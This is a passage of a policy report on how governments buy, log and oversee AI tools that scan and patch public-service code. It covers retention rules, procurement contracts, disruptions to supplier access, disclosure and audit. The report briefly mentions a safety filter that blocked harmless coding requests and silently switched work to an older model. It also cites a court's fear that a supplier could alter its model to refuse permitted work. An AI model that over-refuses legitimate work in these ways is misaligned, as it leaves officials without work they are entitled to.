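A good log of a security repair contains a working attack and may also list other unfixed flaws, so the department should restrict who can read it and record each time somebody does. Testing with dummy accounts and short-lived credentials can keep passwords and claimants' details out of the log. An auditor with clearance can still read everything. What the public may see is a separate decision.

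Sometimes the supplier holds the only full log of a department's exchanges with the model, and it may delete that log or refuse to release it. The department should therefore log the exchanges at its own gateway and secure access to the supplier's copy in the contract. The supplier's copy can be a useful second account. In one set of runs, Dai and colleagues found that the model provider's stored copy of every exchange matched their own exactly.

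### How long to keep the records

From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Kainan and Hershman point out that this duty covers high-risk systems in operation, but does not automatically cover a tool that wrote code for another system. Six months would also be too short for the dismissed letters flaw.

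Public-records law generally sets retention periods through schedules rather than fixing one period for all records. The UK's Public Records Act 1958 requires departments to select records worth keeping permanently and generally transfer them to the National Archives by the time they are 20 years old. Departments largely decide how long to keep the rest. In the United States, federal agencies may destroy records only under a schedule that the national archives has approved. Neither country's main records statute sets a period for AI session logs. How long a log must be kept may therefore depend on whether officials class it as routine computer data, which they can usually delete fairly soon, or as part of the record of a decision about a public service.

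The specimen record belongs in the second group. A department should keep it for as long as the patched code is in use, and afterwards until the time for complaints and legal claims has passed. For code like Alberta's old subsidy portal, that could mean more than 25 years. The department should also keep rejected findings for as long as the code they concern is running.

Full session logs take up much more space. Bhave and colleagues suggest keeping recent logs whole and storing simplified or compressed versions of older ones. Compression is safe if the department can restore the exact original, but a simplified log no longer matches its hash. If the department deletes the log, the signed statement shows only that a log with that hash once existed. For patches to code that decides who gets paid or who can read a letter, the department should keep the full log as long as the rest of the record.

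## Buying AI code review from outside suppliers

Few public bodies can build a capable AI model, so a public body that wants AI to review its code usually has to pay a company. The contract determines who may read the code, whether the public body can see the logs, and what happens if the supplier withdraws the model.

### Four kinds of purchase

A department can buy access to a model, in which case its staff send code to the supplier's computers but write the instructions and build the agents themselves, much as the British hackathon teams did. It can instead buy a finished tool, like the one Microsoft has offered US agencies, with agents that the supplier built and can change. Under a service contract, the supplier runs the scan and delivers a list of findings. A contractor who already maintains a website may also use AI for that work, sometimes without telling the department.

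| Purchase | Who chooses the model | Who sets the filter | Who holds the log | Who approves a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Public body | Public body | Both | Public body |
| Tool | Usually the supplier | Both | Supplier, perhaps with a copy for the public body | Public body |
| Service | Supplier | Supplier | Supplier | Public body |
| Contractor using AI | Contractor | Contractor | Contractor, if anyone | Public body, if the contract reserves it |

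A contract can change these typical positions. Keeping more control takes more staff. An agency with two developers can't build a chain of six agents, so a service may be its only realistic choice. If it buys one, it should ask for the discarded findings as well as the reported ones, because otherwise the supplier's filtering determines how many real flaws the agency never sees.

### What a contract cannot transfer

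A contract can make a supplier answer to the department for a failure, but it doesn't remove the government's own accountability. Suppose a contractor's agent wrote the patch that left 4,000 people without their benefits, and the contract makes the contractor pay up to £200,000. The department recovers some of its costs, but the claimants still complain to the department and the minister still answers to the legislature. The officials who chose the supplier and agreed the terms must also answer for those choices.

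Buying AI code review from an outside supplier can make it harder for ministers to account for failures. If the supplier holds the only log and won't release it, the minister can't explain the failure, however much compensation the department receives. The right to see records may therefore matter more for accountability than the right to damages.

### The terms that matter

The General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the US government's buying, put a standard clause for language-model contracts into effect on 19 October 2026. The clause covers most of the terms a buyer of AI code review would want, though some need tightening.

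The clause generally confines government data to agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorised cloud services, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The supplier must also keep the data separate from other customers' data. A code-review contract should also specify which of the supplier's staff may read the code. AI companies look for signs that customers are misusing their models, and a request to find a way into a benefits website can look like misuse.

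Suppliers may not use government data to train or improve models without express permission. This is easy to write into a contract but hard to check, since the department can't inspect the training data. It has to rely on the supplier's word or an outside auditor's.

FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the supplier must give notice of material changes. For code review, notice should cover changes to a model's safeguards as well as its version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a filter the company added to one of its models that June to block a method of getting it to find vulnerabilities. The filter also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and the system sent blocked requests to an older model. Anthropic says users get a notification, but nobody may be reading notifications during an automated overnight scan,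 so the department could end up with a scan done partly by each model without knowing it. The contract should require every reply to name the model that produced it, in machine-readable form.

The clause requires a system that works in steps to provide a summary of the steps it records and an audit trail that the agency's software can retrieve. But Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the definition of data outputs excludes metadata and logs, so the protections for government data may not fully cover these records. A security log can contain a working attack, so the contract should treat the log as the department's data.

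Suppliers must report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering them, then give daily updates. Federal agencies also have 72 hours to fix their most dangerous flaws. If a supplier leaks a list of unpatched flaws, the department needs to know much sooner, and 24 hours would be a reasonable limit.

The clause is mainly about data, so a department should negotiate liability for a bad patch separately. The supplier will probably argue that the department's own developer approved the patch, which could turn a check meant to protect the public into a defence for the supplier. A fair term might be that approval doesn't excuse the supplier from a fault that a competent reviewer would probably have missed. The supplier will still want to cap what it pays, and a department that agrees to a cap should know what it would have to cover itself.

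The government owns its data and any work made specifically for it, while the supplier keeps its models and earlier intellectual property. But US copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a patch that an agent wrote alone may have no copyright. The department needs the source code, tests and build instructions in its own repository. It also needs permission to show contractor-written code to other companies. Otherwise, a contractor might object when the department sends its own website's code to a rival's AI tool.

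When the contract ends, the supplier must securely delete government data unless told otherwise. Before that happens, the agency should collect its findings, instructions and logs in a format another supplier can use. The government may suspend use of the model at any time, but ending the contract can still be expensive. If the government ends it because of the supplier's failure, the supplier is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the value of the affected order. On a $400,000 order with $250,000 in decommissioning costs, the agency would recover at most $100,000.

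The clause leaves a large gap for code repair because it generally doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses internally and the government neither buys nor accesses. A company that maintains a benefits website and uses an AI agent to write patches may therefore fall outside it. FedScoop reports that the contracting officer can identify internal tools that should be covered. Contracting officers should do this routinely for contracts to write or maintain government code.

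### American, British and Canadian rules

The clause is based on memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs federal agencies' management. Two from April 2025 still appear to be in force. One of them, M-25-21, requires minimum risk-management practices for "high-impact AI", meaning AI that could have significant effects when deployed, as MeriTalk reported at the time. A tool that repairs a room-booking site probably doesn't qualify, but one that rewrites benefit calculations might.

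OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers government purchases of AI. OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) lists the memo's provisions on risk management, a preference for American AI, and protections for interoperability, which is the ability of different suppliers' systems to work together. Interoperability matters most to an agency that may have to replace its model.

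In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, which requires agencies to obtain documents from language-model suppliers. According to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, these include an account of the model's training and its scores on tests of accuracy and bias. Such scores are little help in estimating how often a model's patches break old software, so agencies buying code repair have to ask for that information separately. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

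The final GSA clause requires less than the first draft did. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that in March 2026 GSA proposed an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. Mondaq reports that the draft also banned AI components made or controlled outside the United States, and that industry criticised the draft as too broad. GSA dropped the ban and narrowed the clause's scope. The US government had to compromise despite its enormous purchasing power, and a small public body can expect to get fewer changes to a supplier's standard terms.

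British rules on buying AI code review are more scattered. The Procurement Act 2023 governs how public bodies choose suppliers, but it has no terms specific to AI. The Work and Pensions and Home Office rules described earlier cover accountability for the work in some detail but leave much of the contract's wording to the buyer.

In Canada, Ontario's AI directive requires ministries to assess the risks of every AI system they use, including cybersecurity weaknesses. It also directs them to buy products that can explain their reasoning and to check the output with a wide range of users. A 2024 provincial law allows the government to make binding rules on AI. Unlike the GSA clause, which gives officials wording to put in a contract, the directive sets out what they should check, so its value depends on whether they carry out those checks.

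### What Ontario's auditor found

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) covers staff use of AI websites and the purchase of several AI systems. It does not examine code repair, but its findings on purchasing apply to almost any AI product.

The main purchase was AI scribes, which turn conversations between doctors and patients into medical notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave 30% of the points for a supplier's presence in Ontario and 4% for the accuracy of the notes. Suppliers needed 371 of 530 points to pass, with no minimum on any one criterion. Security, accuracy and control of bias were together worth 93 points, so a bidder could score zero on all three and still pass by 66 points if it got full marks on everything else.

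Supply Ontario approved 20 suppliers. In its own tests, 12 of the 20 systems recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and nine invented information, such as blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Eleven suppliers provided no outside audit report or security certificate, although all of them declared they had the necessary documents. The suppliers ran the tests out of the evaluators' sight, so they could have tried several times and submitted the best result, though the audit doesn't report that any did.

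A buyer of AI code review can avoid these mistakes by testing the products itself. Its staff could prepare a repository that no bidder has seen, containing flaws they already understand, and watch each tool scan it. They should count the work that each tool creates as well as the flaws it finds. Suppose it takes half an hour, or £30 of staff time, to check a finding:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
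| Price of the scan | £5,000 | £20,000 |
| Findings | 1,000 | 120 |
| Real flaws | 60 | 55 |
| Cost of checking | £30,000 | £3,600 |
| Total per real flaw | £583 | £429 |

Tool A costs a quarter as much to buy as Tool B, but more for each real flaw found. It also found five flaws that Tool B missed, so the buyer would still need to know how serious those flaws were.

The auditor also found that buying an approved tool doesn't mean staff will use it. Between April and August 2025, 12,000 staff visited about 400 AI websites, 244 of which had security scores low enough to count as unsafe. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only approved chatbot, accounted for about 6% of staff's use of generative AI sites. Only 3% of staff had taken the voluntary training course.

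Copilot Chat's approved uses included writing software code. If developers preferred other sites for that too, they may have pasted government code into services with no contract. The audit doesn't show whether this happened, because the ministry couldn't monitor what staff uploaded. The ministry says it has since blocked high-risk AI sites, but the auditor has not yet verified this. Blocking will work better if the approved tool is good enough that developers don't look for another.

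### Sending code to a supplier

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's case for sharing published code with model suppliers after only "minimal additional review" can be set out like this:

1. Published code has already passed extensive checks.
2. Anyone can already read it, including the supplier.
3. Therefore, sending it to the supplier reveals little that is new.

The first premise is doubtful, given what the ControlPlane researcher found in published code. But the argument mostly holds because the second premise is true, and giving a supplier a password that is already on a public website doesn't make it any more public.

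The scan's results can be sensitive even when the code is public. In the centre's most notable case, an outsider could run a program on a government project's build machine by posting a specially written comment on a pull request. Anyone could read the code that allowed this, but a report explaining how to do it would save an attacker a lot of work. The supplier may have a copy of that report before the department has fixed the flaw, so departments should review how the supplier stores its model's replies, even for published code.

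Neither premise holds for closed code, which nobody has checked for publication and outsiders can't normally read. It may contain passwords, the layout of internal networks or the rules a department uses to detect fraud. Some of it may belong to a contractor. Someone who broke into the supplier's systems could read all of it.

Closed code still needs scanning, because attackers can find flaws without seeing the code or can steal a copy. AISI judged that it could give a commercial coding agent its platform's private code. Before a department does the same, it should scan the code for passwords with a conventional tool, change any it finds, and check that it has the right to share the code. It could also remove the most sensitive files, but the AI review would then miss any flaws in them. The department could review those files with a model on its own machines, but that model would probably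 be less capable, so officials have to decide whether the extra secrecy is worth the flaws it may miss.

### When the model disappears

Anthropic supplied the models that Alberta used and that CISA reportedly uses. The company's long dispute with the US government in 2026 showed two ways that a public body can lose access to a model.

Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses, and the company refused. On 3 March the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, formally designated Claude a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that cites the later court opinion. NDTV reports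 that the government had previously applied such labels to foreign companies suspected of helping spies, and that a judge blocked Anthropic's blacklisting that March.

The next interruption came with far less warning. Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) recounts that at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the models. Anthropic says it could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order covered cyber defenders in partner countries.

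On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available again the next day. It is unclear whether the shutdown interrupted CISA's scanning. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported during the shutdown that the agency had recently gained access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model that the order did not name.

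The Pentagon dispute continued in two courts because the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a California judge ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to refuse permitted work (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

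That ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. But contractors may have to find out where they use its products in government work, report that use, and stop using them for the Pentagon if told to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

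In the first case, the customer's own government ordered the removal and allowed up to six months, while in the second, the supplier's government cut off customers around the world within hours. No commercial contract could have prevented the cutoff, because a supplier can't promise to disobey its own government. Analysts at the University of Surrey therefore advise countries to negotiate access guarantees between governments. These would help, though a government might suspend them too, citing national security.

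### The cost of switching

A programme that loses access to its AI model still has its existing findings, conventional scanners and developers. If the AI only reports flaws, an interruption of less than three weeks mostly delays the discovery of new ones. An interruption is more serious for a department that depends on an agent to write patches, because it can delay fixes past their deadline. The June shutdown lasted longer than the 14 days that the Department for Education's draft policy allows for fixing a critical flaw.

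Switching models may be relatively easy. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre says that many of the leading models perform comparably at scanning code if the process around them is well designed. Tests by Anthropic offer some support, as several less capable models, including two from other companies, could also find the flaws that had alarmed the US government. But Anthropic wanted to show that its own model was not unusually dangerous, and it tested only a few flaws. The centre has published no results for individual models, and its claim does not cover repairing flaws.

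Most of the work of switching suppliers is outside the model. Staff have to rewrite instructions made for the old model, such as the five Claude Skills from the hackathons, and security officials have to approve the new supplier. The error rate measured for the old filter no longer applies. Testing the new model on flaws the team has already fixed helps, but a small test is weak evidence of which model is better. If the old model found 32 of 40 such flaws and the new one finds 29, the difference could easily be due to chance.

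A public body can do much of this work in advance by keeping a second model in regular use. Repeating a tenth of the hackathons' scans with another model would have cost roughly £1,300 in tokens. Getting security approval and a contract for the second supplier would cost more, but the department could then switch in days.

The second model should, if possible, not depend on the same government as the first. In June Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). A foreign department that used Anthropic with OpenAI as its reserve could have had its access to both companies' newest models restricted. An older model might be enough, since the June order named only two models. Another option is an open-weight model, which a department can download and run itself, so the developer can't withdraw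 the copy. US agencies have less freedom here because the GSA clause does not exempt open-weight models from its rules on foreign control.

### Suppliers' interests

Suppliers publish accounts of their customers' successes to help sell their products. The figures in an account like Anthropic's report on Alberta can all be accurate and still mislead, because the supplier chooses which customers and results to describe and is unlikely to choose a customer with poor results.

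The public body also has a reason to cooperate, since the story makes its officials look modern and competent. It should disclose any discount or extra help it receives in return, and refuse any term that stops it from publishing its own results, including false findings and rejected patches. Other governments could then compare products without relying on the sellers.

A supplier that sells both the tool that finds flaws and the one that fixes them has a further conflict of interest, because every extra finding, and every finding labelled "critical", gives the customer a reason to buy more repairs. This matters even if the supplier is honest. AISI's source-code reviews exaggerated the severity of many flaws with no sale at stake, and a company that profits from such exaggeration has less reason to correct it.

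A department has good reasons to buy the scanner and the repair tool from one company. The repair tool can use everything the scanner found, and the department has one contract to manage and one company to hold responsible. Separate suppliers might each blame the other for a failed patch.

A department can keep these benefits if it doesn't let the supplier judge its own work. It should pay a fixed price or pay by use, because a fee for each finding rewards false alarms. Its own officials should rank the flaws, and someone outside the supplier should repeat the test attack before and after the repair. The department could also occasionally use another company's tool to scan code that the supplier has declared safe. That company would have its own reason to report flaws, so it too should have to prove each one with a working test.

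## Public trust and outside oversight

A claimant who uses a benefits website can't tell whether the department has fixed the code behind it, so she has to rely on someone who can. Most accounts of AI-assisted repairs to government code have come from organisations that benefit from reporting success.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished people's trust in an institution from the institution's trustworthiness, which is whether it deserves that trust. She later described trustworthiness as competence, honesty and reliability.

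The public's trust in a department may not match the quality of its patches. Persuading people to trust a department with poor patches would harm them, because they would keep entering their addresses into an unsafe website. O'Neill therefore wanted people to be able to tell which institutions deserve their trust, rather than to trust more.

A department that uses AI to write patches is competent if the patches remove flaws without breaking the service. It is honest if it reports failed patches as well as successful ones, and reliable if it remains both competent and honest when staff are busy. An outsider could check competence by repeating the original attacks, honesty by comparing public statements with internal records, and reliability by following the same figures for several years.

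O'Neill doubted that publishing more information would be enough. If a department published every session log from a year of repairs, a claimant would be no better informed. O'Neill wanted institutions to give an account to people with the time and experience to assess it. The claimant then only has to judge whether those people are independent, whether they saw the records, and whether they have criticised the government before.

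### What surveys have asked

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). They found that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulation governed it, up from 62% about two years earlier. They also found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that risked serious harm. In the United States, 62% of the 5,410 adults the Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024 had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

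Neither survey included a question about AI that repairs government code. The British one covered AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, but people may feel differently about the two uses. Someone who objects to a model judging their claim might welcome one that finds the flaw exposing their address, or might object more strongly after learning that a bad patch can stop payments. In a useful survey, respondents would read about the dangers of leaving flaws open and of releasing patches that nobody has read, then choose which they would rather accept. Their answers would be evidence of what people want, but not of whether any department's patches work.

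The British government's October 2026 plans don't yet provide the regulation that most respondents wanted. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

### The dispute over disclosure

Supporters of secrecy can argue that a report explaining the letters flaw also shows attackers how to steal letters. Until the patch is live, the report helps attackers more than claimants, who can do little with the information. Even publishing only the number of flaws can help attackers, since a department that admits to 40 open critical flaws becomes an attractive target.

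The Department for Work and Pensions has used a similar argument about AI that looks for fraud in benefit claims. Amnesty International reported in July 2025 that the department justified its secrecy by saying disclosure could help people exploit the benefits system, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny*. Amnesty replied that these systems often rely on characteristics such as race or disability, which nobody can change in order to cheat.

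The case for keeping a flaw secret is strong before the department patches it, because an attacker can use the flaw as soon as they know about it. The case is much weaker once the department has patched every copy, because the flaw is then useless to attackers. It is weaker still for published code, because when a department merges a patch into a public repository, anyone can compare the old and new versions and work out what was wrong.

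Supporters of openness can argue that nobody outside government can check a claim of success without evidence. On 12 October the AI minister told Parliament that two pilots had used AI to "find and address" 1,352 vulnerabilities (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The December statement carried by CNA covered only the critical ones. Both claims could be true, because "address" might include adding a compensating control or accepting a risk. But the government has published no breakdown of the findings by severity or department (Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*), so outsiders can't tell whether the December claim covers ten flaws or a thousand.

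The government's own evidence doesn't settle this either. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the press release accompanying the minister's statement, supports its figure of over a thousand fixes with a link to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's account of the hackathons, but that account covers 407 findings.

Ministers' statements about the attack itself are harder to fault. In LBC's *‘Serious cyber incident’ forced DWP to take down online systems*, the Work and Pensions Secretary, Pat McFadden, said he couldn't say more "at this stage" about the cause. That was reasonable while investigators were still working, since a fuller answer might have helped the attackers.

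Three days later, however, the Prime Minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, and used this to argue for human control of AI. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government has not identified the tools or methods, and that its assessment is not a completed forensic finding. If ministers use one detail of an investigation to make a political argument, they should say when they will publish the evidence for that detail.

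CISA has disclosed less than the British government, since it has not even confirmed that its scanning programme exists. It could argue that confirmation would prompt attackers to look for the same flaws before agencies fix them. That argument became much weaker in July, when the news leaked and attackers learned as much as the public. CISA could now confirm the programme and say how many flaws remain open across government, without naming any agency or describing any flaw.

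Publishing the code lets outsiders check it without waiting for an official statement. Olly Maxwell, an analyst at the security firm Huntress, told ITPro that hackers constantly search public repositories, so they have probably found the same flaws as ControlPlane. He opposed closing the code because the government would lose warnings from researchers and the underlying carelessness would remain.

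The ControlPlane researcher found a password belonging to the Planning Inspectorate. The Inspectorate said its monitoring tools had detected his activity immediately and that it was already treating this as an incident when he contacted it. That may be true, but nobody had revoked the password in the 18 months before he used it.

### What to publish, and when

A public body can publish a general account of a scan before the fixes are finished. While projects were still repairing their code, the Apache Software Foundation described how it had scanned its repositories.

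The public usually has to wait for technical details. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that Anthropic expected its count of confirmed flaws to rise from 1,500 to as many as 3,900, and said the public would learn more as disclosure deadlines expired. After a disclosure deadline, the finder of a flaw may publish it, often even if no fix exists. These deadlines put pressure on software companies, whose customers can protect themselves or switch to another product.

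Publishing an unfixed flaw in a benefits website would mostly harm claimants. A better rule for government would be to publish the details soon after the patch is live. If the department hasn't fixed the flaw by the deadline for fixing it, it should have to report the flaw privately to an auditor or a legislative committee.

Officials can delay publishing a review indefinitely if they have no deadline. City AM's *Government under fire as data breach review finally goes public* describes how officials reviewed the British government's handling of sensitive information in 2023 and withheld the review for nearly two years. They released it after pressure from the chair of a Commons committee and the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. According to the review, data breaches resulted from mass exports from databases, misdirected emails and personal details hidden in spreadsheets.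 These findings would have been of little use to an attacker, and other departments could have learned from them much sooner.

A department can publish aggregate figures earlier, provided they include unfixed flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reported that repair times fell from 50 days to eight, for example, a figure that contains no technical details. But if a department learns of 100 flaws, fixes 80 in eight days each, and hasn't started on the other 20 after 200 days, its average time to fix is still eight days. It could keep that average low by ignoring every difficult flaw. The department should therefore also publish the number and age of its open flaws, and how many it downgraded or accepted as risks.

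For a small agency, even these figures could show attackers where to look. The government could publish combined totals for all departments and give each department's figures to an auditor, who would see the technical records in confidence and publish only conclusions.

An auditor can evidently tell the public something important about a ministry's security without showing attackers how to exploit it. The Auditor General of Alberta did this in an audit of the province's online login service, which has over 3.7 million personal accounts and gives access to 70 government services. The audit found that automated identity checks sometimes failed and that the department had not noticed. It also recommended stronger encryption for some data, which the published summary does not identify. The audit did not concern AI, but it criticised Technology and Innovation, the ministry that had Claude scan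 the province's code.

### Who could check

A department can check its own work more cheaply than outsiders can, and with fuller access to its records. The Home Office standard and Alberta's AI policy both rely mainly on such internal checks. But a department can keep bad results to itself. According to Computer Weekly, the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained internal documents showing bias in a model that the Department for Work and Pensions uses to score almost a million requests a year for advance payments. Some of the evidence came from fairness analyses that the public would not otherwise have seen. After the November attack, the Prime Minister told the department to commission an expert-led review. Such a review brings in outside expertise, but the department commissioning it may choose the reviewers and their questions.

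A central cyber unit can compare departments and has more expertise than most of them. Narayan's October statement extends the British unit's AI programme across government, so a central unit is the only one of these arrangements that the British government has specifically backed for AI code repair. The unit's main weakness as a checker is that it would be overseeing its own programme.

AISI, Britain's AI institute, tests models. Narayan told Parliament that it has more than 100 technical specialists, and that Britain needs independent expertise because it can't rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. These specialists could measure how often a model writes faulty patches, but a low rate wouldn't show whether one department's patch is correct. AISI also depends on AI companies and the US government for early access to new models, and the minister said Britain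 had spent weeks negotiating to keep that access.

A privacy regulator can investigate when personal data is at risk. Stavrou and Martin, in *DWP confirms cyber attack forced pension and benefits systems offline*, report that the British regulator contacted the department after the attack. The regulator would have a clear reason to investigate the letters flaw, but much less reason to examine a patch that stopped payments, since that harm is mainly lost income.

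A supreme audit institution, such as Britain's National Audit Office or a Canadian auditor general, audits a government on behalf of its legislature. It usually has strong legal rights to see records and can publish findings that embarrass ministers, but it can't order a department to fix a flaw. Alberta's AI policy allows the auditor general to follow up breaches, and the Ontario audit of AI purchasing shows how much an auditor can find. Nobody cited here has proposed that auditors test AI-written patches, although their existing powers might well allow it.

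A legislature can question ministers in public within days, but its members often know little about the technical facts. Within about two days of the November attack, one Commons committee chair called it a "wake-up call" and another said it was right to take "swift action", though neither could have known much about the cause. UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) records an MP's question about what the attack had cost the department. A minister replied on 3 December that the department had not made an estimate.

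That was a fair answer so soon after the attack, but it shows that a written question can only obtain facts the government has already collected. To test the October claim, an MP could ask how many of the 1,352 vulnerabilities are still open, how old the oldest serious one is, and how many departments have downgraded. Departments that keep a proper register should have those numbers.

Ten days before the Department for Work and Pensions detected a cyber attack, a House of Lords committee called for a cabinet minister dedicated to national resilience, according to ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*. Parliament would then have one person to question, though that minister would still depend on the same officials for answers.

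### A public register

In *AI Use by Government Must Be Part of the Public Record*, the commentator Nault proposes a searchable public register of the AI systems that Alberta's public bodies use. The use of AI to redraw the province's electoral boundaries prompted the proposal. Each entry would name the public body, the supplier or model, and the system's purpose. It would also say whether the system handles confidential information, whether the use is "high-impact", and whether a person must review the output. Nault also sent the proposal to the opposition party.

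The proposal has some official support. Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner published comments on responsible AI governance in July 2025. Nault reports that the commissioner has recommended that the province consider a searchable register.

Britain already has a standard form for records of algorithmic systems. In *Welcome minister, the next Horizon scandal is here in your department*, Waller (2024) urged incoming ministers to require a complete record, including an assessment of accuracy, for every algorithmic system that affects decisions about people or policy. Horizon was the faulty Post Office accounting software that led to the wrongful conviction of people who ran local branches.

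Neither proposal was written with code repair in mind. A tool that patches a benefits website doesn't decide anyone's claim, so officials could leave it off a register, even though one of its patches might stop thousands of payments. Nault's list of high-impact uses includes benefits administration, which might cover the tool. A government that sets up a register should settle this by listing any AI system that writes code for a public service.

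A claimant could learn from an entry that the department uses AI to write patches and that a person approves them, but not how many patches failed or how carefully anyone reads them. The entry would be more useful if it linked to regularly published figures and audit reports.

Nault would also treat prompts and outputs as public records, with exemptions for privacy and security. The security exemption would cover nearly everything about an unpatched flaw, and officials might be tempted to keep using it after the patch. Under his proposal, an applicant could ask the commissioner to review a refusal, and the commissioner could then decide whether the danger had passed.

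### The CSIS proposals

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, proposes a new federally funded research and development centre for the United States. Such centres do long-term technical work for the government without being ordinary agencies. CISA would first design a better system for tracking cyber breaches. The centre would then take over the routine data work, apply the same definitions to every case and remove details that identify victims. It could publish quarterly trend reports as a "trusted scorecard for secure software and models".

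CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would oversee the work. CSIS also supports a 30-day government review of powerful new models before release, followed by a broader review that includes academics and non-profits. One of the reviewing organisations would have access to the models' training data and weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. CSIS wants the reviews to be as transparent as possible, so that companies can predict them and the public can trust them.

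These proposals don't include an audit of AI-written patches. A record of breaches would not include the patch that stopped payments, because no one broke in, and it would include a fake fix only after an attacker had used it. But the same centre could also collect figures on patches, such as how many agencies released, how many they reversed and how long flaws stayed open. Fixed definitions would be particularly useful, since departments can otherwise count findings, vulnerabilities and fixes differently.

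The choice of overseer matters more for patches than for breaches at private companies. If CISA scans agencies' code, it shouldn't also oversee the centre that reports how well the scanning works. CAISI or an auditor would be a better overseer for the centre. Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that sells AI and security products, funded the report, which recommends wide adoption of AI defences. That funding is a reason to examine the recommendation carefully, but it matters less to the case for independent figures.

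The table compares the arrangements. Apart from the £24 million for the British central programme, the costs are rough judgements.

| Who checks | Access | Independence | Powers | Cost | Proposed or adopted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The department | Full | Low | Can stop or reverse a patch | Low | Home Office, for AI-assisted code; Government of Alberta, for AI generally |
| Central cyber unit | Whatever departments share | Low for its own programme | Mostly advice and coordination | £24 million for expansion | Narayan, for finding and fixing flaws |
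| AI institute | Models; code by agreement | Fairly high towards suppliers, lower towards government | Testing and advice | High, because specialists are scarce | Narayan, for testing models; CSIS (CAISI), for breach reporting |
| Privacy regulator | Records that involve personal data | High | Investigation and enforcement | Moderate | Nault, for reviewing refusals to disclose government AI records |
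| Supreme audit institution | Broad, in confidence | High | Published findings and recommendations | Moderate for a sample | Government of Alberta, for AI generally |
| Legislature | What ministers and witnesses provide | High, though party loyalty can reduce it | Public questioning and new laws | Low | Already questions ministers on cyber security |
| The public, through a register | Basic facts about each system | High, but depends on officials' entries | Public pressure; a right to seek review under Nault's plan | Low | Nault and Waller, for government AI generally |

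### When one unit scans, advises and reports success

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran the hackathons and published their results. The October press release came from four bodies, including the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI, which had a part in the hackathons. After the November attack, the coordination centre and the National Cyber Security Centre joined the investigation. If the attackers had used a flaw that an earlier scan missed or ranked too low, these two bodies would have had to report on a failure of their own programme. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would be awkward for them to investigate whether it did.

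A unit that wants money for a larger programme can make its existing one look better than it is without anyone lying. It can choose which total to announce, what counts as "critical" and when a finding is closed, and each of these choices may be defensible on its own.

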